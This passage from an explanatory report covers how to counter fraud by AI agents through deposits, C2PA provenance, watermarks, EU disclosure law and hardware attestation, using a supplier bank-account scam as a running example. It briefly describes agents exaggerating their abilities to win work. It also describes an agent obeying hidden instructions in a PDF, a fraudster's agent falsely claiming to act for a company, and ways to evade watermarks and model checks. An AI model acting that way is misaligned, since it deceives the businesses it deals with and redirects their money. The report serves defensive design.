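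Legal liability can deter fraud without tying up money in advance, but only if the victim can find the owner and the owner can pay. An organisational identifier such as an LEI helps the victim find the owner. The owner could still be a new company with £1 in the bank, so a registry might require newcomers to have insurance. The insurer would then have a reason to investigate them.

Registries could also be liable for their mistakes. Edelman suggested this for trust seals, along with publishing the complaints against certified sites. Suppose 2% of applicants to an agent registry are fraudsters, and spending £50 to vet each applicant cuts the share among listed agents to about 0.5%. If the registry has to pay £10,000 for each fraudster it lists, vetting saves it about £150 per applicant in payouts. Without that liability, the registry would lose the £50 and turn away paying customers, as TRUSTe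 would have. But if liability is too high, a registry might refuse every newcomer.

There is still little public evidence on deposits for AI agents, so a registry would have to find the right amount by experiment. It could randomly assign new agents different deposits and count the frauds, false accusations and honest applicants who gave up at each level.

Operators could make deposits affordable for small firms by covering many of them with one deposit. If Ledgerline put up £60,000 on behalf of 3,000 suppliers, that would be £20 per supplier, and Ledgerline would get the money back if nothing went wrong. The deposit would cover only one large fraud at a time, so after a fraud Ledgerline would also have to limit what its agents could do until it replaced the money. But Ledgerline would lose £60,000 if it let a fraudster open an account in Harrow's name, so it would have a strong reason to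 phone Harrow before opening the account.

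## Provenance of content and of the agent's software

Suppose the request to change Harrow's bank account comes with a picture of a letter from Harrow's bank confirming the new account number. A *provenance record*, meaning signed information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, could show that the picture came from the bank. A *watermark* could show that an AI system made it. *Attestation*, meaning signed evidence about the software running on a computer, could show whether the agent that sent the picture is the program Ledgerline says it is.

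Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the others. A bank may use AI to write genuine letters, a forger can alter a real letter without AI, and an agent running the right software may pass on either kind of letter.

### How a provenance record works

The best-known provenance format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The format's basic unit is the *manifest*, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

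To make a manifest for the letter, the bank's software writes down the statements, for example that the bank created the picture on 1 December. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the statements, which ties them to this file. It then signs the record with the bank's secret key and attaches it to the file, along with a certificate that names the bank. Brightwell's software checks the certificate and signature, hashes the picture again and compares the two hashes. If someone has changed a digit of the account number, the hashes won't match. A program that makes a legitimate edit, such as cropping the picture, can add a new signed record that refers to the old one.

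*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature can't reveal unrecorded edits or prove that a photographed scene is real. A camera that signs its pictures will also sign a photograph of a forged letter. Northgate could also sign a forged letter with its own certificate, so Brightwell has to check that the certificate is in the bank's name.

### Security problems in C2PA

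*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the C2PA specifications and tests products that use them. It concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

Software may accept certificates that the issuer has cancelled. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes the revocation check optional because asking an issuer about one certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would be more private, but C2PA forbids that method.

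The signature also doesn't have to cover the whole file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photo's location unprotected, so the researchers could change it, and a checking tool displayed the false location. They could also replace the signing date in C2PA files. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

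According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), C2PA's certification programme verifies that products follow the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and that nobody examines the source code. They have no complaint about the underlying cryptography. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026.

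A false location would hardly matter for the bank letter, because the hash covers the account number. Revocation matters much more, because a thief with the bank's old key could sign a letter with any account number, and Brightwell's software might accept it.

### What survives copying and reposting

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove a C2PA record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In a Washington Post test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the record on an AI-generated video or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to click through to the description to find out.

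A platform can also read the record, label the post and then discard the record. The online publication Indicator tested labelling in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105. Some failures began with the AI tool, since Meta's didn't seem to add C2PA records. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Meta's tool marks images in another format, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

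An ordinary email attachment usually arrives unchanged, so Brightwell is more likely to receive the bank's record than someone who sees the letter on social media. But a forger can send a screenshot, which lacks the record, and many honest suppliers send screenshots too. Brightwell can therefore infer very little from a missing record, just as it can infer little from a missing signature when few senders sign.

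A watermark can help recover a lost record. An image watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, which may survive a screenshot. It holds only a little information, but this can include a number for looking up the full record on a server. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds that if the watermark and the signed record disagree, a reviewer has a concrete reason to investigate.

### How text watermarks work

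A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and often has several reasonable choices. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) shows how a developer can hide a pattern in those choices. A secret key, combined with the preceding text, determines which possible next tokens count as matches. The model chooses matches slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a detector with the same key later counts them.

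In Every's 55-word sample, eight words could be swapped for others without changing the meaning. Seven of the eight matched the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the ordinary version, the number expected by chance. Eight words are too few to be sure that a text is watermarked, because ordinary text would produce seven or more matches about once in 28 tries.

Longer texts give more reliable results. As an illustration, suppose a watermark raises the share of matches from 50% to 65%, and the detector's threshold is high enough that it wrongly flags no more than one unmarked text in 1,000:

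| Length of text | Words that could be swapped | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 170 words | 25 | 3% |
| 690 words | 100 | 46% |
| 2,750 words | 400 | 99.9% |

A lower threshold would catch more watermarked texts but also flag more human writing. Anthropic hasn't published the settings it uses for Claude, so outsiders can't calculate its real error rates.

A request to change a bank account may be only 60 words long, which is too short for the EU's code of practice on marking AI content to cover. The code excludes text of under 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University, which also quotes Anthropic's warning that the mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them.

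On 20 November, Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't check text for Claude's watermark. Developers have a reason to restrict access to their detectors. In the method Every describes, the same key writes and detects the mark, so anyone with the key could put the mark on other text. Digital signatures avoid this problem because checking one takes only the public key.

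### Why a watermark doesn't name a principal

Even if Brightwell could check for the watermark and found that Claude had written the request, it couldn't tell from this whether the request came from Harrow's agent or the fraudster. Both may use Claude, and its watermark would be the same whoever gave the instructions.

The mark also doesn't prove that AI did most of the writing. A press release written by a person could carry an AI mark even if a company used Claude only to tidy or translate it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

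A developer could give every customer a different watermark, but anyone with the detector could then track customers from one text to another, and the watermark still wouldn't identify the sender. A fraudster could copy several paragraphs from a genuine Harrow email, watermark included, and insert a new account number. That change would invalidate a digital signature, but a watermark is meant to survive small edits.

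The same limits apply to checks on files. OpenAI has a public tool that looks for C2PA records and watermarks in images and audio. A positive result shows that the file carries signals associated with OpenAI's tools, but not who used those tools. If the check finds nothing, the file could still come from another company's AI.

### Legal duties to disclose AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires *providers*, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read.

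An amendment gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. It took effect on 27 July, according to the privacy association IAPP. The extra time covered only marking, so from August these systems still had to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and say on whose behalf it is acting. A hidden watermark isn't enough, because the reader can't see it. The guidelines suggest a label at the top of an email, for example. They are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

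Many messages between agents fall outside these duties. If Harrow's agent writes to an agent at Brightwell's Dublin office and no person is meant to read the message, Harrow's agent doesn't have to disclose anything or mark the text. The marking duty also doesn't cover web requests, such as the one that enters a new account number on Brightwell's website.

Organisations that use AI must themselves label *deepfakes*, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty for text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The duty for text also does not cover ordinary invoices.

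Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms). Social media platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50 to keep the marks, although the Commission strongly encourages them to.

Providers must also make their marks detectable. Under the guidelines, they may use their own detectors until common standards exist, but marking without any means of detection doesn't comply. Stellman's report that most people can't check for Claude's watermark is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company has signed the voluntary code of practice and will publish more technical guidance.

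California's transparency rules took effect at about the same time as the EU's, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Otsuka and colleagues note that China's rules for labelling AI content date from September 2025.

### Fraudsters who ignore the rules, or follow them

An AI-generated picture of a forged bank letter would probably count as a deepfake, so the forger would be legally required to label it. But a forger trying to steal £48,000 would have little reason to fear an additional fine. The forger can also use a model that doesn't add watermarks, or run an openly available one with the watermarking code removed.

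Brightwell can't identify fraudsters by a missing AI label, even if every honest sender obeys the law, because honest people have no reason to call themselves AI. Suppose it receives 1,000 genuine messages, 600 from AI agents and 400 from people, plus 25 fraudulent ones that AI wrote. If all the honest agents disclose that they are AI and none of the fraudsters do, 425 messages have no label, and only about 6% of those are fraudulent. A missing signature, however, is strong evidence of forgery when every honest sender signs its messages.

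A fraudster's AI agent could also begin an email with "I am an AI assistant acting for Harrow Valves." This looks just like the disclosure expected under the guidelines, but the agent doesn't act for Harrow. Brightwell needs a credential signed by Harrow to check that claim. The Commission recognises the problem and suggests that agents could prove their identity and authority with the EU's digital identity wallets, but it doesn't require this.

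The duty has more effect on established companies, because they can be found and have turnover to lose. It gives them a reason not to pass their agents off as people, but Brightwell still has the same problem when a stranger writes.

### How attestation works

To find out what software an agent is running, Brightwell can ask the computer's hardware instead of the agent. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an *enclave*, and sign a statement about what they have loaded there. If Ledgerline runs its agent in an enclave, a check could work like this:

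1. Brightwell sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The processor provides a hash of the program that it loaded into the enclave. This hash is called the *measurement*.
3. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the program has just created. It uses a secret key that is protected inside the chip.
4. Brightwell checks this signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects, which Ledgerline or an independent auditor has published.
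5. For the rest of the conversation, Brightwell accepts only messages signed with the program's new key.

Without the last step, an imitator could forward Brightwell's random number to a genuine Ledgerline computer and present the answer as its own.

Every update to the program changes its measurement, so Brightwell needs a new expected value each time. If it keeps accepting old values, an attacker can run an old version with a known flaw. Brightwell also has to trust the chip maker, and the chip has to withstand attacks by whoever owns the computer.

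Companies already use a related method to identify their own software. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, which checks a running process before giving it a short-lived certificate. Its checks don't always involve special hardware.

*Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (Barros, 2025) proposes combining attestation with the technology behind mobile phone SIMs. A phone company would keep each agent's secret key in the company's own secure hardware and sign on the agent's behalf. If necessary, it would first check that the agent runs in an approved enclave. A thief who copied the agent's files wouldn't get the key, but someone who had taken control of the running agent could still ask for signatures. The proposal is only a concept, since no SIM standard covers software agents.

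### Checking which model answers

Most commercial agents send their text to a language model on another company's computers. When an attested program does this, the measurement covers the program but not the model. The company hosting the model could save money by secretly replacing the advertised model with a smaller one, which would matter to Ledgerline if it had chosen the original for its resistance to hidden instructions.

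The most direct solution is for the hosting company to run the model in an enclave too and include the model's file in the measurement. Otherwise, Ledgerline can compare the hosted model's answers with those of the advertised model. If the advertised model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time and the substitute 60% of the time, asking the question about 190 times would give Ledgerline a 90% chance of detecting the substitution, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if the hosting company recognised the test, it could send those questions to the advertised model and everything else to the cheaper one.

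Lugoloobi and colleagues' method of recognising a model by its actions could also help, although it worked poorly when the surrounding software changed.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that receivers check an agent's current state as well as its identity, because an agent can pass an identity check and then exaggerate its abilities, for instance in its agent card, to win work from other agents. The receiver sends a challenge, and the agent has to respond with evidence of its current context and workload. The system includes a watermark that anyone can detect without a secret key, which would help to attribute an answer to a model.

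In tests on an experimental blockchain network, Xu and colleagues' system took seconds and cost less than a dollar in network fees. That would be acceptable for a £48,000 payment but much too slow for every web request, when checking a signature takes less than a millisecond. A watermarked answer also does not fully prove which model an agent uses, because an imitator could send the challenge to the right model and copy its reply.

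### What attestation leaves open

Even if Brightwell knows exactly which program and model Harrow's agent is running, much of what determines the agent's behaviour may be missing from the measurement:

| What differs | Does the measurement change? |
|---|---|
| The agent's program | Yes |
| The language model | Only if it is included in the measurement |
| The agent's standing instructions | Only if they are included |
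| Its memory of earlier conversations | Usually not |
| A PDF that it read this morning | No |
| The customer who is using it | Usually not |

Harrow's agent would therefore pass the check after reading the PDF with hidden instructions to change the account number. Ledgerline could have the enclave sign a list of hashes of every document the agent read. That would help an investigator later, but a hash doesn't show whether a document is true. Brightwell would have to see the documents themselves to look for hidden instructions.

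The fraudster with a Ledgerline account would pass too, since Ledgerline runs the same program for all its customers. If the software were openly available, the fraudster could run it on their own attested computer.

Attestation is more informative about small, ordinary programs than about language models, because an auditor can read such a program and work out what it will do with any input. Ledgerline could route its agents' outgoing messages through a short program that blocks any account number the customer hasn't approved. Brightwell could then verify that this program was running unaltered, and wouldn't need to predict how the language model would react to a PDF.
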